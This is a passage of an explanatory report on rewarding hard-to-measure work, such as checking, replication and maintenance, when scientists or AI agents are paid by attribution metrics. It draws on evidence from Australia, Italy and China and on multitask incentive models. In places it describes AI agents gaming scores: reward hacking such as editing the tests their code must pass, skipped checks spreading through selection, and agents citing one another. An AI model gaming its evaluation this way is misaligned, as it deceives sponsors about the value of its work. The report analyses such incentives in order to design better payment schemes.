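# Rewarding hard-to-measure contributions when AI agents are paid by attribution metrics

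## How researchers and AI agents are credited and paid

Most research is joint work, and whoever funds it must decide how much credit each participant gets for the result. For decades, universities and funders have relied mainly on counts of publications and citations. Developers of AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision) now face the same decision about groups of agents. Some propose using a formula to compute each agent's share of the result, then paying or funding the agent accordingly. In both settings, the numbers barely reflect some of the most useful work.

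Suppose four agents are trying to make training a language model cheaper. One proposes ideas, one runs experiments, one checks the results, and one maintains the shared code for launching jobs and storing data. Over a month, the proposer suggests twelve changes to the training procedure, and the experimenter tries them all. Eleven do nothing, and one appears to cut the cost of reaching a given test score by 9%. The checker then discovers that some of the test questions had leaked into the training data, reruns the experiment without them, and finds a saving of 4%. A sponsor must decide how to divide $10,000 among the four agents for the month's work.

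Equal shares are simple, but they give no agent's owner a reason to supply a better agent. Payment by visible results would favour the proposer and the experimenter. If the sponsor pays in proportion to the saving, the checker has cut the group's income by more than half by showing that most of the claimed saving did not exist, even though this kept the sponsor from paying for it. The maintainer's code may run so smoothly that nobody mentions it, and three other groups may be using it without paying.

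### Attribution metrics and the work they leave out

An attribution metric is a number that assigns a contributor a share of the credit for a joint result, and on which pay or funding depends. Four are common in science. A publication count is the number of papers that carry a researcher's name, and a citation count is the number of times later papers cite them. The h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005, combines the two. It is the largest number *h* such that *h* of a researcher's papers have at least *h* citations each. Twelve papers with 12 citations each give an h-index of 12, while five papers with 500 citations each give only 5. The journal impact factor measures a journal rather than a researcher. A journal's impact factor for 2025 is the number of citations that year to anything it published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of research articles and reviews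 it published in those two years. A committee that judges a researcher by impact factor therefore credits each paper with its journal's average rather than the paper's own citations.

These numbers fit the definition only loosely, because none of them really divides credit among contributors. When five people write a paper, the usual practice gives each of them full credit for it. Some counts instead give each author a fifth, so a student who did the experiments gets the same credit as a colleague who lent a machine. When a scheme pays agents, the shares of $10,000 have to add up to $10,000. Designers of such schemes often derive the shares from a value function, which gives the worth of what any subset of the contributors would have produced. The best-known method is the Shapley value, in which a contributor's share is the average value they add over all the orders in which the group could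 assemble.

A hard-to-measure contribution is work that adds value but leaves little trace in the metric in use. What falls under the term therefore depends on the metric. Suppose that the sponsor counts new positive results and their size:

| Kind of work | Example | Trace in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | The checker finds the leaked test questions | Negative: the saving falls from 9% to 4% |
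| Replication | An agent repeats another group's experiment and gets the same answer | None, since the result is not new |
| Maintenance | The maintainer repairs a fault that had been losing a tenth of the data | None |
| Coordination | An agent notices that two others are about to run the same job, and stops one | None, since the job never ran |
| Negative results | The experimenter writes up the eleven changes that did nothing, which spares others the trouble | None, or eleven failures |
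| Framing a question | The proposer suggests measuring the cost of reaching a fixed score, not the cost of each training step | Credit goes to whoever answers the question |

A contribution can be easy to count but hard to measure. Anyone can tally the reviews a scientist wrote or the reruns a checker made, but the tally does not show whether a check prevented a mistake that would have mattered. That depends on what would have happened without the check. A checker who works carefully for a month may have no caught errors to report because colleagues happened to make none.

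### Four things that payment can mean

Unlike a scientist, an AI agent has no living expenses to spend a bonus on, and "paying" it can mean at least four different things.

The most literal way to pay an AI agent is to give money to its owner. The incentive then acts on a person or company, and the agent may have no information about the amount. If an agent that checks work earns little, its owner can rewrite its instructions, replace its underlying model, or hire it out for other work. The owner can also register one agent under five names to collect five shares, which is called identity splitting.

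Payment can also be compute (processor time) or a budget for further work, like a laboratory's grant. The score then determines what work happens next, even if no agent changes its behavior in response. If the proposer's share allows more proposals and the checker's small share allows fewer checks, more of the group's proposals will go unchecked.

Scores also determine which agents survive, because the operator keeps and copies the agents with high scores and retires the rest. This selection can spread a behavior even if the agents don't want or learn anything. Suppose that a tenth of a large population of agents skip their checks, and that skipping always puts an agent in the top half by score. Each week the operator deletes the bottom half and makes one copy of every agent in the top half. The skippers' share goes from 10% to 20%, then 40%, then 80%, and reaches 100% in the fourth week.

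Reward during training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. A flaw in the scoring rule can therefore give the model a tendency that persists in jobs where nobody applies that rule.

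The distinction between these kinds of payment matters for nearly every claim about agents' incentives, because evidence about one kind may be of little use for understanding another. Studies of cash bonuses for scientists cover people who know the rule, want the money and can plan around it, so their findings should apply best to the owners of agents, who are people and firms. Evidence about hiring and promotion is more relevant to the survival of agents, which also works by selection. Reward during training has no close counterpart in scientists' careers, so evidence about it has to come from experiments on AI models. A model will not respond to an attribution metric at all if its parameters are fixed, it has no record of its past scores and its owner does not care about them.

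An operator can tell an agent in its instructions that it will earn a fee. The model may then act as paid people do in the texts it learned from, even if no money, compute, survival or training is at stake. Payments to owners can also become a training signal, perhaps without anyone having decided that they should, if a developer trains its next model on the records of the best-paid runs.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and gaming

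The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, with the money supply in mind, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law now has the broader meaning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the group of four, the number of positive results may indicate the experimenter's skill fairly well until the experimenter's budget depends on it.

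Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, formulated a similar law in the same decade that also covered harm to the activity being measured. He argued that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity they wanted to monitor. When a school drills its pupils for a test, the score becomes less informative and the teaching gets worse.

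Metric gaming means raising a measured score without a matching gain in what the score is meant to measure. A scientist who cuts one study into three papers is gaming a publication count. Researchers call similar behavior in AI systems reward hacking. The system meets the scoring rule without doing the intended task, for instance by editing the tests that its code has to pass. A metric can also do harm without gaming. If a scientist gives up replication for work that committees count, the scientist has not cheated, so better detection of cheating will not bring the replication work back.

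### What the reformers ask for

Organised resistance to the counts began with opposition to the journal impact factor. On 16 December 2012, during the annual meeting of the American Society for Cell Biology in San Francisco, a group of journal editors and publishers drafted the *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (DORA), which was published the next year. They pointed out that the impact factor began as a tool to help librarians choose journals and has defects as a measure of scientists. Citations within a journal are very unevenly spread, the number combines research papers with reviews, editors can manipulate it, and the underlying data were not open. Their main recommendation is to stop using journal-based metrics to judge the quality of an article or a scientist's contribution, including in hiring, promotion and funding decisions. They also make 17 more specific recommendations,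 including that funders and universities consider datasets and software as well as papers, that publishers encourage information on what each author did, and that suppliers of metrics open their data and methods and specify what counts as manipulation. A designer of payments for AI agents could adopt the recommendations on openness and manipulation almost word for word.

Hicks, Wouters and colleagues were more comfortable with metrics. Their Leiden Manifesto, published in *Nature* in 2015, sets out ten principles for using them well. Indicators should support expert judgement, not replace it, and should fit the mission of the person or group being evaluated. Those being evaluated should be able to verify the data. Evaluators should also revise their indicators regularly and avoid false precision, such as reporting the impact factor to three decimal places when one is enough. The ninth principle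 is the most relevant to pay. It recommends using several indicators because indicators change behaviour and a single one "will invite gaming and goal displacement". The manifesto's example is an Australian formula from the 1990s that funded universities largely by how many papers they published. This example shows a single indicator failing, but it does not show whether several would have worked better.

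Organisations that sign the European Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment, of July 2022, commit to changing their own procedures. Most of them also belong to the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which coordinates the work. The four core commitments are to recognise diverse contributions, to base assessment mainly on peer review with numbers in support, to abandon inappropriate uses of journal and publication metrics, and to avoid rankings of institutions. CoARA's *The Commitments* lists peer review, teamwork, mentoring, and the roles of data stewards and software engineers among the contributions that deserve recognition. It also rules out replacing the old criteria with "different but equally narrow criteria". Anyone who responds to unpaid checking by paying for each check risks doing this.

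Progress since then has been slow, at least as measured by action plans, which each signatory must produce within a year of signing. The agreement had 921 signatories in early 2026, 800 of them formal members of the coalition. CoARA's *Action Plans Analysis* counted 288 plans in June, a little under a third of the number of signatories, though some of the remaining organisations will have signed too recently to owe one. That same month, the European Commission published a study by independent experts of how the plans were progressing, and SwissCore's *ARRA 3 years on* summarises it. The experts analysed 263 plans and interviewed 15 signatories. Most plans specifically address how to recognise diverse contributions, but only about one in six goes into any detail on rankings. Many institutions are waiting for national laws, funders' rules or ministry decisions that they do not control, and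 unwillingness was not the biggest obstacle.

Plans are also weak evidence of practice. AQU Catalunya, the quality agency for Catalan universities, has reported meeting 86% of its objectives for the first year and 40% of a plan that runs to mid-2029, but this is a self-assessment by one enthusiastic member. A survey by one of CoARA's working groups, which SwissCore also describes, found instead that publication counts, grant income and citation metrics still weigh most in judgements of excellence and careers, while peer review and mentoring remain undervalued. Nobody seems to have shown yet that the agreement has changed who gets hired or funded.

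The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, reached a similar view of the evidence in an April 2026 policy brief. It says that narrow performance measures push researchers toward quantity over quality and undervalue collaboration, openness and policy support, partly because these are hard to quantify. It concedes that there is less evidence on whether the new assessment methods work, and urges governments to fund pilots and study the results. The OECD also calls for open data, an end to the use of commercial rankings in assessment, and cautious trials of AI to help assessors. It wants less assessment overall because evaluation already takes too much of researchers' time. The time needed for evaluation will matter at least as much for agents, which can produce results far faster than anyone can judge them.

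American policy has taken a somewhat different turn. In NIH's *Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (2026), the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research, criticised its own field's reliance on publication and citation counts and invited comments between 18 June and 19 August. It named seven areas:

- rigour and reproducibility
- sharing of data, software and models
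- training and mentorship
- collaboration
- entrepreneurship and translation into products
- basic and high-risk research
- public impact

CoARA's members want to protect much of this work, and the European agreement relies mainly on expert judgement to recognise what the counts miss. NIH instead asked for "specific, measurable indicators" of such work. Expert judgement is expensive and hard to apply consistently, but a new indicator is subject to Goodhart's law, as the old ones are, once money depends on it. NIH did at least ask respondents to describe unintended consequences.

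AI is now putting pressure on both publication counts and peer review. In *Can national research assessment systems survive the AI storm?* (2026), Rushforth, Wouters and Waltman argue that a publication count cannot remain a sound basis for funding when AI can generate plausible papers in bulk. They cite a 33% rise between 2025 and 2026 in articles submitted through ScholarOne, a system that many journals use. At the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning meeting, AI agents alone wrote 21% of the 76,000 reviews. Rushforth and colleagues consider national systems that pay by output the most exposed, large peer-review exercises somewhat less so, and advisory reviews such as the Dutch one the least. In the Dutch system, panels talk face to face with the groups they evaluate, and no funding depends directly on the result. A sponsor with $10,000 to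 divide cannot separate evaluation from funding in this way.

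## What happened when researchers were paid by publications and citations

Several governments and many universities have tied money or promotion to publication and citation counts, and researchers have compared what scientists did before and after. These cases are natural experiments, in which researchers use a rule that a government changed for its own reasons as a test. Because the government doesn't choose at random whom the rule affects, the reliability of the result depends on how sound the comparison is.

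### Publication counts in Australia

The Australian formula that the Leiden Manifesto criticises began to distribute money in the mid-1990s. It divided research funds among universities by graduate student numbers or completion rates, research income and publications, with little regard for a paper's quality. Linda Butler reported in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (2003) that many universities then passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had "earned" it, though they did not have to. *Science of science* (2022), an overview of research on citations and evaluation, gives the example of someone who maintains infrastructure that everyone uses but publishes nothing. A university that receives money for all its papers together can still afford to employ that person, but once each department keeps what its own papers earn, no department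 has much reason to pay them.

In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), Butler found that Australia's share of papers in the Science Citation Index, a database of established journals, had risen by 25% in a decade. Meanwhile, the country's citation impact had fallen from sixth among 11 OECD countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993, and it was falling further behind ninth place. Butler also divided journals into quarters by impact. According to LabOnline's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*, the number of Australian academic papers between 1995 and 2000 doubled in the lowest quarter and rose by 50% in the next, but rose by only 20% in the top half. Butler concluded that universities were responding to a formula that paid for quantity.

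Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström, in *Perverse effects of output based research funding* (2017), redid the analysis with longer time series and rejected her conclusion. They found that Australia had raised both its share of the world's papers and the quality of its research after it introduced the formula. They argued that any effect of payment by output on quality was positive.

Part of the dispute is about timing, because Australia had already fallen to tenth place by 1993, before universities received any money under the formula. According to *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019), Butler replied in 2017 that universities knew about the policy and had begun to respond well before it formally started. She added that a paper in a low-impact journal is not necessarily poor, and that Australians had also published more in high-impact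 journals, though their output there grew more slowly. Her point about anticipation is plausible, but it makes her explanation harder to test, because a decline that came before the payments no longer counts against it.

Total impact can rise even when growth is concentrated in weaker journals. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers in strong journals, with 10 citations each, and 40 in weak ones, with 2 each. If it then publishes 120 and 70 at the same citation rates, total citations rise from 1,080 to 1,340, while the average per paper falls from 7.7 to 7.1. Whether this is a success depends on whether the government wanted more good papers or better papers on average. This arithmetic does not settle the dispute, because van den Besselaar and his co-authors hold that quality rose too. Butler's figures for 1995 to 2000 fit the timing of the formula better than the ranking does, but we can't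 tell from growth in Australian papers alone whether scientists in other countries were also moving into minor journals.

Norway's funding system also rewarded publications, but it paid more for those in a higher tier of outlets. *Science of science* reports that Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch compared Norway with Australia in 2016 and found neither falling impact nor a shift to lower-impact journals in Norway. This suggests that a fairly crude adjustment for quality can prevent the problem Butler described. But if van den Besselaar and his co-authors are right, Australia did not have that problem, so Norway's adjustment may not have prevented anything.

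### Citation thresholds in Italy

The Italian rule affected individual researchers' careers. Under a 2010 law, anyone who wants to become an associate or full professor must first obtain a national qualification. In the sciences and engineering, candidates had to reach the threshold on at least two of three indicators: journal articles, citations and h-index. In the first round, in 2012, the thresholds were the medians for people already at that rank. The agency that computed the indicators counted self-citations, so scientists could move closer to promotion by citing their own papers.

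*Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions* (Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2018) followed 886 scientists in four fields from 2002 to 2014. Three fields counted citations in recruitment decisions. The fourth, applied economics, did not, and served as the comparison. Self-citations per article rose most among the scientists with the most to gain. In managerial engineering, they rose by 179% for assistant professors, 91% for associate professors and 43% for full professors. Among assistant professors, they rose by 73% in psychiatry and 33% in genetics. In all three fields, scientists with relatively few citations increased their self-citation more than well-cited colleagues did. Applied economics had no significant increase.

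The 179% rise started from a low base of about half a self-citation per article, so it amounts to only 0.85 extra self-citations per article. The 73% rise in psychiatry was larger in absolute terms, at 1.88 per article. Either increase could matter to someone just below a threshold.

A much larger study found a smaller effect. In *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021) objected that Seeber had studied only three of the 109 fields that used citation thresholds, too few to support general conclusions. They compared self-citation by 15,037 professors in 2008–2012 and 2013–2017. Self-citations per paper rose from 1.74 to 2.00, or about 15%. They estimated that self-citation rates rose by 9.5% on average after adjusting for co-authors, international collaboration, specialisation and the number of earlier papers a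 professor could cite. The increase appeared in every discipline and rank, and its size varied with how much the professor stood to gain.

The sample used by Abramo and colleagues may understate the response because it contains only people who held university posts in every year from 2001 to 2017. It leaves out younger scientists who got their first post under the new rules. Abramo and colleagues also warn that a rise in self-citation need not be gaming, since an author who had been careless about citing their own relevant earlier work may become careful once citations count. Even so, citation scores would no longer measure the same thing as before, and comparing them across years would be misleading.

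Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for the same behaviour at national scale. Their measure also picks up citation clubs, whose members agree to cite one another. For each country *c* and year, they computed "inwardness":

*I*<sub>c</sub> = 100 × *S*<sub>c</sub> / *C*<sub>c</sub>

Here *C*<sub>c</sub> is the number of citations to papers that the country published that year, and *S*<sub>c</sub> is the number of those that came from papers with an author in the same country. They compared Italy with the other members of the G10, a group of 11 rich countries. Italy's inwardness rose by 1.8 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, close to the average of 1.2. Between 2008 and 2016 it rose by 8.3 points. The average rise in that period was 4.0 points, and the next highest was Germany's, at 5.5. Italy had the largest increase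 in 23 of 27 fields.

The acceleration began around 2010, slightly before the rules changed. Baccini and colleagues attribute this to the measure, which groups citations by the year of the cited paper, so a citation made in 2012 or later to a 2010 paper counts toward 2010. They also considered two rival explanations. International collaboration raises inwardness, but Italy had no unusual increase in collaboration. Italian scientists might also have specialised in narrower topics, which would leave them fewer foreign papers to cite. No data rule this out, though it would be odd for nearly every field to do so at once, only in Italy, just as the rules changed.

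Abramo and colleagues criticize the measure because, if an Italian and an American write a paper together, it counts every later citation from the United States as an Italian self-citation. They also point out that it covers fields in which promotion did not depend on citations. Economics is among the 23 fields where Italy's inwardness rose most, yet the promotion rules for economists counted no citations, and the applied economists in Seeber's study did not cite themselves significantly more. A national research assessment that began in 2011 also used citation data, which may have given economists another motive. If it did not, the result suggests that part of the Italian increase had some other cause.

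D'Antuono and Ciavarella, in *The false myth of the rise in self-citations* (2019), dispute the whole finding. They compared Italians among the world's 100,000 most-cited scientists with those from other countries, and concluded that self-citation was not a significant problem among the Italians. But scientists this highly cited had the least need to cite themselves to clear a threshold set at the median. The result is therefore consistent with Seeber's finding that less-cited scientists responded most.

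Baccini and Petrovich (2023), in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, found that the rate of country self-citation fell over time in most of the 50 countries they examined. Twelve countries, including Italy, Russia, Indonesia, Iran and Egypt, had anomalous trends, and all twelve had adopted policies that directly or indirectly rewarded citations. But Baccini and Petrovich traced these policies after they had identified the anomalies. A stricter test would start with every country that rewards citations and count how many have no anomaly.

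### Cash for papers

Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, in *Changing Incentives to Publish* (2011), used records from the journal *Science* to compare cash bonuses with other rewards. They counted manuscripts from 30 countries between 2000 and 2009. Eleven of these countries introduced a new reward for publishing in that period. They controlled for fixed differences between countries, trends common to all of them, and spending on university research.

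| Reward for publishing | Countries that introduced it | Change in submissions | Change in papers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus to the author | China, South Korea, Turkey | +46% | −2%, not significant |
| Funding for the institution | Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, New Zealand, Norway | +24% | +21%, not significant |
| Promotion or salary | Germany, Spain | +12% | +34% |

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are cash bonuses the right incentive for science authors* (2011), a post on a blog about academic publishing, concluded that bonuses increase submissions but not success. The estimates from Franzoni and colleagues support the claim about submissions better than the claim about success. The uncertainty range for the effect of cash bonuses on publications runs from a fall of nearly half to a rise of more than three quarters, so the estimate cannot show that bonuses had no effect.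 The acceptance rate for countries with bonuses was about a third lower in the main analysis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Franzoni and colleagues allowed for international collaboration and the nationality of the journal's editors. The result for promotion and salary is based on two countries. Franzoni and colleagues say that they could not test for causation and that other reforms may have accompanied the rewards.

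*Science* published about 800 papers a year throughout, while annual submissions rose from 7,895 to more than 12,500. Bonuses could therefore change whose papers the journal published, but could hardly change the number. Each additional submission also took up editors' time, and sometimes referees' time, and none of these schemes paid for it.

China paid the largest bonuses. Around 1990, the physics department at Nanjing University paid $25 for each paper in an indexed journal, and other universities copied the idea. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) covers 168 such policies from 100 universities, with rewards from $30 to $165,000 for a single paper. The average reward for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* rose from $26,212 in 2008 to $43,783 in 2016, about five times a professor's average annual salary by the estimate the paper used.

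The universities also changed their payments over time, which shifted the reward from the number of papers toward the prestige of the journal. Zhejiang University raised its payment for a *Nature* or *Science* paper from $6,000 in 2002 to $45,000 in 2015. Over the same period, it cut its payment for a paper in *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that is much easier to get into, from $900 to nothing.

A professor at Heilongjiang University, which paid a flat price per paper, published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal and collected more than half of all the cash rewards the university paid out between 2004 and 2009. He kept finding new crystal structures in his laboratory and reporting them to the same journal. The papers may all have been correct, in which case he broke no rule and the university got what it had offered to pay for.

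Quan and colleagues credit the bonuses with China's growth in publications, but they did not test whether universities that paid more published more. The number of Chinese papers in indexed journals grew nearly 18-fold between 1995 and 2013. National spending on research grew about 34-fold, which could explain the increase without the bonuses.

In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying cash for papers and to stop relying on counts of indexed papers in hiring and promotion. Committees were to judge a few representative works instead. The effect of these rules is still unclear. The ministries issued them at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed how much scientists published and on what subjects, so comparing national totals before and after does little to isolate the rules' effect. A university can also move a bonus into salaries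 or annual appraisals, where no document gives a price per paper. A convincing test would compare universities that had paid large bonuses with those that had paid small ones, and could start with the policies that Quan and colleagues collected.

### Paper mills and bought citations

Paying researchers by count also creates customers for paper mills, businesses that mass-produce poor or fabricated papers and often sell places in the author list. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 32,786 suspected paper-mill papers from lists that specialists had compiled. The number of suspected papers was doubling every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific publications was doubling every 15 years.

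The fraud depends partly on the people who are supposed to check papers. At *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor who handled each article, Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors with suspicious patterns, such as accepting far more papers that were later retracted than chance would predict. They made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30.2% of the articles it later retracted. Twenty-five of them had also written papers that the journal retracted. A group of AI agents that relied on a few checkers would have the same weakness if the checkers could take a share of the payment for work they approved.

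The clearest link to academic rewards comes from ARDA, a company that guarantees publication in journals listed on its website. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus, a major citation database, indexed 39 of the journals on the 2020 list and later removed 13 of them (33%), compared with 0.5% of its journals overall. ARDA repeatedly replaced journals after Scopus removed them. Richardson and colleagues attribute this to customer demand, since many employers give credit only for papers in indexed journals.

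Richardson and colleagues did not compare institutions that pay by count with institutions that don't, so their work cannot show how much of the fraud any payment rule causes. Detection has improved, and they concede that better searching may explain some of the apparent growth, but specialists believe that most paper-mill products remain undetected. Richardson and colleagues also cite a survey from 2022 and 2023 in which 46.7% of medical residents at hospitals in southwest China admitted to buying or selling papers, writing papers for others, or having others write theirs. The ministries had already banned cash bonuses by then, but some respondents may have been describing earlier years, and a young doctor may need a paper for promotion even if no one pays for it.

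Researchers can also buy citations. In 2024 Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues posed as a fictional scientist and bought 50 from a vendor. This one purchase shows that the market exists, but not how large it is. Abramo and colleagues note that citation swaps between allies are very hard to detect in large datasets, because each citation looks like any other. Someone who owned many AI agents could have them cite one another without using a vendor. Seeber and colleagues recommend excluding self-citations for scientists, but with agents this would help only if the sponsor knew which ones had the same owner.

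### Work that nobody counted

There is much less direct evidence that reviewing, teaching, mentoring or helping colleagues declined than there is of gaming. Baccini and colleagues list the neglect of teaching and public engagement among the known effects of metrics, citing works that include a worldwide survey of academics about the pressure to publish and a study of university education departments in Britain. Such research can show that academics feel pushed away from unrewarded work, but it does not measure how much less of it they do. Baccini and colleagues also describe the evidence on the effects of indicators in general as mainly anecdotal until recently. None of the studies of Australia, Italy or China measured hours of teaching, numbers of students supervised or the care that referees took.

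The imbalance is partly due to the data. Self-citations appear in the same database that produces the score, so anyone with access can count them for thousands of scientists over decades. No database records the conversations that senior scientists stop having with struggling students. The thin record of displacement is therefore weak evidence that displacement was small. Journals keep records of how often referees decline, and universities keep records of who teaches and supervises whom. Researchers could measure displacement better by comparing these records for scientists on either side of a promotion threshold.

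Of the 168 Chinese policies that Quan and colleagues examined, 118 paid only the first author. Another 25 did the same except for papers in a few prestigious journals. Just 13 offered the other authors a share of the reward for every eligible paper, for instance half for the second author and a quarter for the third. A colleague who checked the analysis or kept the instruments running would usually have received nothing, however large the bonus. Some colleagues may have helped anyway, out of friendship or because they expected to be first author next time. Economic models of workers with several tasks predict that effort will move toward whatever earns money, but these cases don't show how much it moved.

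### What before-and-after comparisons cannot show

Governments usually change several policies at once. The Italian law of 2010 also created a national evaluation agency, which began a separate assessment of research the next year, and South Korea introduced its bonuses as part of a wider programme to improve universities. *Science of science* argues that attributing a national trend to a funding rule requires tracing how the rule reached individual scientists and how their responses added up to the trend. The Italian evidence comes closest to doing this, because it shows that the scientists with the most to gain changed their behaviour the most. The Australian debate is still largely about national totals.

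Those who conclude that metrics improved research usually rely on citations, which the incentives can inflate. In Italy, the promotion rule gave scientists a reason to produce citations, so a rise in citation impact after 2012 could reflect better research, more self-citation or both. The problem is smaller in Australia, where the formula paid for papers and not citations, but more papers still contain more references, which add to citation counts.

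These comparisons also don't show whether the old arrangements were better. Italy adopted thresholds after decades of complaints about nepotism and rigged competitions. Some extra self-citation might be acceptable if the thresholds kept out weak candidates with powerful friends. Finding out would require comparing the later work of people promoted under each system, not just self-citation rates.

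Most of the evidence about individuals comes from researchers who already had jobs. It shows how they adapted, but not who left science or never entered it because the metrics did not reflect their strengths.

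## What models predict when only part of the work is rewarded

Paying scientists for papers and citations gave them reasons to neglect refereeing, teaching and helping colleagues, but nobody has measured how much they did so. Economists have instead calculated how a worker with several tasks would respond if only some of them earned money. Other models trace which habits spread when newcomers copy whoever scores best, without assuming that anyone responds to money. Both kinds of model are relevant to AI agents, since pay can influence an agent's owner and operators can use scores to decide which agents to keep.

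### Tasks that compete for effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the standard model of the multi-task problem, in which a worker with several tasks shifts effort toward the ones that are rewarded. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

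Either side can be right in the model. Suppose that a school pays a salary plus a bonus for tested skills, and that teachers do some untested teaching without a bonus. If the teacher does not mind risk, the best bonus per hour is

*b* = *B*<sub>1</sub> − *d* × *B*<sub>2</sub>

Here *B*<sub>1</sub> is the value to the school of one more hour on tested skills, *B*<sub>2</sub> is the value of one more hour on untested skills, and *d* is the number of untested hours the teacher drops for each tested hour added. The teacher's cost of effort, *C*, determines *d*, which equals *C*<sub>12</sub>/*C*<sub>22</sub>, where *C*<sub>12</sub> is how much an extra tested hour raises the cost of another untested hour, and *C*<sub>22</sub> is how much an extra untested hour raises that cost. A teacher who dislikes risk should get a smaller bonus, because test scores depend partly on luck.

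Suppose a tested hour is worth $20 and an untested hour $30. If each extra tested hour displaces half an untested hour, the best bonus is $5, a quarter of what the tested hour is worth. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −$10, so the school should pay no bonus. But tasks can also help each other. If an hour on basic skills makes creative teaching easier, so that the teacher adds a fifth of an hour of it, the best bonus rises to $26. The damage therefore depends on how strongly the tasks compete, as well as on how hard one of them is to measure.

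Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder attends to detail, and without some attention to detail the job is worthless. They assume that the builder will willingly work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and does not care how to divide them, so the owner can ask for a sensible division. If the owner adds any bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder spends every hour on finishing on time and the job becomes worthless. A flat fee is therefore best, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

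The builder drops the unrewarded details for even a tiny bonus only because the model assumes complete indifference between tasks. A builder who took some pride in the details would not abandon them for a dollar. The result is therefore a good argument for weak rewards where important work is invisible, but it doesn't show that any bonus ruins that work. Flat pay also requires workers who will do something useful without a bonus. Language models often meet this condition, because they will attempt a check on request whether or not anyone pays for it.

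Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer who can divide the tasks between two people should give one all the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and the other the rest, with weak ones. In the group of four agents, the sponsor could pay the experimenter by results and give the checker a flat budget. This should be easier than reorganising a school, because creating another agent costs little. Some tasks can't be separated, though. For example, an experimenter decides how carefully to record the data while running the experiment, and a checker can't make that decision afterwards.

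Rules can also replace pay. The model predicts that workers will face more restrictions in jobs where performance is hard to measure, because they need less incentive to do a neglected task once a tempting alternative is removed. An operator can enforce such restrictions in software, for example by blocking an agent from submitting any result it has not run twice.

A worker who earns a bonus for output has reason to run a machine hard and skip its upkeep, unless they own the machine and bear the loss when it wears out. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of sales while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no incentive pay. Other theories could also explain the pattern. By the same reasoning, the maintainer's owner would look after the shared code if the three other groups that use it paid a fee, provided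 someone could count the use.

A measure can distort effort even when there is only one task. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that pay based on something other than the employer's real objective will not generally produce the best effort, even from a worker who is indifferent to risk. How much is lost depends on how the measure relates to the objective. Suppose a sponsor pays a checker $10 for each error it finds. In half of all papers, an hour of checking finds ten typing errors that are worth $10 in total to fix. In the other half, it finds one serious error worth $100. The fee is right on average, because two hours of checking, one on each kind of paper, earn $110 in total and are worth $110. But the checker earns ten times as much per hour from the papers with typing errors, so it will concentrate on those.

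One remedy is to let someone use judgement when setting pay, but an employer can promise a discretionary bonus and then withhold it. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) finds that better objective measures sometimes make judgement more useful. In those cases, these measures make the continuing relationship more valuable, so the employer has more to lose by breaking the promise. This mechanism requires a long relationship, so it doesn't help a sponsor who hires an agent for one job.

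### A version for AI agents

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the multi-task model to AI agents in March 2026. They assume that the quality of a piece of work has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that its effort is limited. The agent then allocates effort as if it gave each task an effective weight:

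- measured task: λ*r*<sub>i</sub> + (1 − λ)*w*<sub>i</sub>
- unmeasured task: (1 − λ)*w*<sub>i</sub>

In these expressions, *w*<sub>i</sub> is the task's true value to the sponsor and *r*<sub>i</sub> is its weight in the evaluation. λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's behaviour driven by the evaluation. The remaining share, 1 − λ, is driven by the agent's own concern for what the sponsor wants.

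Suppose an agent runs experiments, checks results and maintains code. The output of each task is the square root of the effort spent on it, so a second hour adds less than the first. Total effort is 1, λ is 0.9, and all the tasks have a true value and reward weight of 1. A measured task then has an effective weight of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and an unmeasured one has a weight of 0.1. The best division of effort is proportional to the squares of these weights. If the evaluation covers only experiments, the agent should divide its effort between experiments, checking and maintenance in the ratio 1 : 0.01 : 0.01.

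| Tasks measured | Effort on each measured task | Effort on each unmeasured task | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3% | 1.73 |
| One | 98.0% | 0.98% | 1.19 |
| Two | 49.8% | 0.50% | 1.48 |
| Three | 33.3% | – | 1.73 |

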